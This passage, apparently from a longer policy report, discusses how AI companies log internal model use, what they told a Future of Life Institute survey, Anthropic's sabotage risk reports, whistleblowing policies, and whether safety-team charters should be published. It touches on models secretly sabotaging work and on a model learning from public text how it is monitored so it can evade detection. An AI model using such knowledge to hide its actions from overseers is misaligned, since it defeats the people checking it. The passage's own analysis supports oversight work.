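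OpenAI may soon have to document more about its safety teams' access. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of training runs on their most advanced models. The paper's early guidelines for these documents cover investigating misalignment incidents. A company that followed the guidelines could state in that part of the document which staff may read the training records, and an outside reviewer could then check whether those staff had read them.

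### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

A survey can get answers on points that companies leave out of their own documents. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published survey answers from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In November, it published answers from the same three companies (Zhipu was by then called Z.ai), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither set includes answers from Meta or Microsoft.

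One question asked which safeguards each company required when it gave its staff broad access to its most advanced models. The options included:

- logging everything staff send to the models and everything the models return, and keeping it for at least 30 days
- analysing all internal use for abnormal activity
- limiting access to "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse dangerous requests, to staff with a research need and for a set time

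In July, Zhipu and xAI ticked the box for 30-day logs. Zhipu also ticked the box for analysis of all internal use. xAI didn't, so it may have been keeping logs that nobody routinely read. xAI also said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI ticked no boxes and referred to its Preparedness Framework, which required extra safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI said it had no such models.

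In November, OpenAI gave the same answer. Google DeepMind wrote that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied with the product, the type of harm and the use. Only one company ticked the option for 30-day logs, so at least one of the two that had ticked it in July no longer did. That company may have changed its practice, interpreted the question differently or skipped it. An investigator who relied on the July answer could have been wrong about whether the logs existed.

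OpenAI's answers also show why an unticked box is poor evidence that a company does no logging. OpenAI ticked none of the logging options in 2025, but by 2026 it was monitoring staff's use of its models closely enough to count the alerts. It may have started in between, or it may have been logging all along and preferred to describe its policy in its own words. The reason it gave no longer applies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

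In another of its November answers, OpenAI said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Until those tests finished, OpenAI had to rely mainly on its own staff to notice a problem, and staff who couldn't read the logs would have had little chance of noticing a subtle one.

The answers about investigations are harder to trust than those about logs. The four companies that said their whistleblowing staff could investigate independently all chose the most favourable of the three descriptions that the Future of Life Institute offered. That description may be accurate for all four, but the institute uses such answers in an index that compares AI companies' safety, so each company had a reason to choose it, and an outsider would find it hard to prove any of them wrong.

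Outsiders can at least compare OpenAI's answer, which covered investigations of senior managers, with its published policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the policy was unclear about the compliance team's independence from executives and had no separate process for allegations against senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may have such a process internally, but an employee who wanted to report an executive would have to trust that it exists.

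The survey also had no question about whether a safety team may read the logs of internal use. A future edition could include questions about how many safety staff can open those logs without the product team's approval, and how long the last access request took. Companies would find it harder to give vague answers to these questions because the answers are numbers.

### Inside a sabotage risk report

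Some details of one large internal inquiry at Anthropic are public. In 2025, the company produced a pilot report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might commit sabotage, for example by secretly undermining the work people gave it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses how the company made the report. The analysis took six months and required information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report described nine representative paths to catastrophic harm.

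Consulting hundreds of colleagues would have been unnecessary if the logs and documents had contained everything the paper needed. Those conversations also had the advantage that nobody was being accused of anything. An investigator who asks the same people about a failure will probably find some of them less forthcoming.

Six months is also much longer than many retention periods, so an inquiry of this size needs to save its evidence at the start.

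Bowman also found that working with real deployments revealed critical constraints that had not come up in hypothetical exercises. This is a reason to give internal reviewers records of how staff use a model, as well as descriptions of how the safeguards are meant to work.

Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reviewed the report. METR also reviewed it but saw little of the sensitive evidence. An internal team is better placed than an outside reviewer to check the company's claims against its records, if the company allows it to.

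An internal team would not meet the standard of independence that Anthropic now sets for outside reviewers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* bars anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic, or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, from conducting an outside review. Anthropic pays its employees, and they are likely to own some of its shares. The company therefore has good reason to use both kinds of reviewer. It could make them more effective together by letting the internal team tell the outside reviewers which records to ask for.

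Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and added regular risk reports to its policy later that month. Each risk report must cover the evidence about the models, the safeguards, and any noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The required contents don't include what the internal reviewers asked to see or whether they got it.

Outside reviewers have to judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks. They receive it with almost no redactions, and Anthropic expects to spend "some time" on their follow-up questions, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the underlying records. If each report included a paragraph listing the records the internal reviewers had requested and identifying those they hadn't received, the outside reviewers would know what to ask about. Adding this paragraph would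 take Anthropic very little effort and wouldn't reveal what was in the records.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a charter that describes a safety team's authority seems to add little security risk. Companies have sensible reasons to withhold one, since an attacker who knows which staff can open the training records knows whose account to steal. But a charter doesn't have to name those staff or the systems they use, and many safety researchers already put their names on published papers.

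Insiders might also learn how to avoid detection. An engineer who knows that investigators can search work messages may make a sensitive request by phone. AI models are a newer concern. Developers train them partly on public text, so a later model might learn from a detailed account of how its developer monitors it. OpenAI addresses evasion in its October publication, part of which covers how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they do.

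This is a good argument for keeping detection rules secret, such as the words that trigger an alert, but a much weaker one for keeping a charter secret. A model that learns that safety staff may read every training log can't do much with that information unless it can also keep its actions out of the log. Knowing about this access may also make engineers follow the rules more carefully, which is what the company wants.

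Lawyers will worry more about having to explain in court why nobody read an important log. The charter can reduce this risk by giving the team permission to read the logs without promising that it will read any particular one. A plaintiff could still argue that the company should have used this power, but could make the same argument if the charter were unpublished, after obtaining it in court.

A published charter may also be vaguer than a private one, because lawyers and press officers might change a promise such as "any log within four hours" to "appropriate access". Safety staff would then be worse off than with a precise internal rule. A company can avoid this by writing the internal version first and publishing as much of it as possible.

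### The case for publishing

AIWI and more than 35 other signatories have called on AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. They argue that publication lets outsiders evaluate a policy, helps current and prospective employees decide whether to trust it, and makes the company accountable for its commitments. The same arguments apply to a charter for investigations. For example, a researcher with offers from two companies would want to know whether each one lets its safety team read the logs.

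OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024, which allowed AIWI to review it and send the company a list of the policy's weaknesses. The January 2026 version is 13 pages long and, in the preliminary view of AIWI, at least partly addresses eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's comments, so the criticism may not have caused the improvements.

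Anthropic has also become more open. In the November 2025 survey, it said its whistleblowing policy was not public but it expected to share more soon. It then published a policy on reporting breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. AIWI notes that this policy covers only those breaches, and that other misconduct fell under policies that weren't yet public. A 2026 update lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches, which should suit a safety researcher who has noticed something odd but doesn't yet have the evidence to accuse anyone.

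AIWI overreached when it argued that, because no other company had published its policy, the others' systems were unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. A company with a weak policy does have more reason to hide it, but some companies keep nearly everything private. AIWI reported in January that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their policies, and those companies are too different to share one explanation. In the survey, Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies, but outsiders can't tell how good those are.

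On balance, companies should publish the parts of a charter that concern authority: which kinds of records the team may open, who can refuse, how quickly, whether staff must answer questions, and which searches are forbidden. They can leave out detection rules and the names of systems and investigators. Anthropic's approach to its risk reports would work well here. The company discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

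Publishing the charters would also help companies compare their rules. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosing incidents. There seems to be no such framework for access either. If two or three companies published their charters, safety staff elsewhere could show their executives that a competitor already allows the access they are requesting.

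### The day-38 investigation under published policies

Suppose the company in the day-38 example has copied OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. The evaluator reports the toxic gas answers to the compliance team as a safety concern. The team promises to tell the evaluator once it has finished its review, but the policy sets no deadline. If the evaluator alleges misconduct instead, the company should acknowledge the report within two business days and normally give an update within 30 days. By that deadline, day 68, it will have deleted every log from before day 38.

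A procedure like OpenAI's new one for misalignment would be faster if the company accepts that the problem falls under it. A loosened filter may not count as misalignment, because the model might have behaved exactly as its developers set it up to. If it does count and needs only a minor investigation, the company has 12 business days to publish, until about day 54. The logs from days 8 to 23 will be gone by then unless the safety team has them saved first.

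Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is unlikely to cover a dangerous answer about gas in a kitchen. The policy is about catastrophic risks, and such an answer would normally fall under the company's other safety rules.

None of these published procedures specifies whether the log system's owner may refuse the evaluator's request. An internal charter could, and the evaluator could quote it to the manager on day 38 even if it had never been published. If the company had also published the charter, a manager who delayed the request until day 43 would be breaking a public promise, and the company's lawyers would have their own reasons to press the manager to act sooner.
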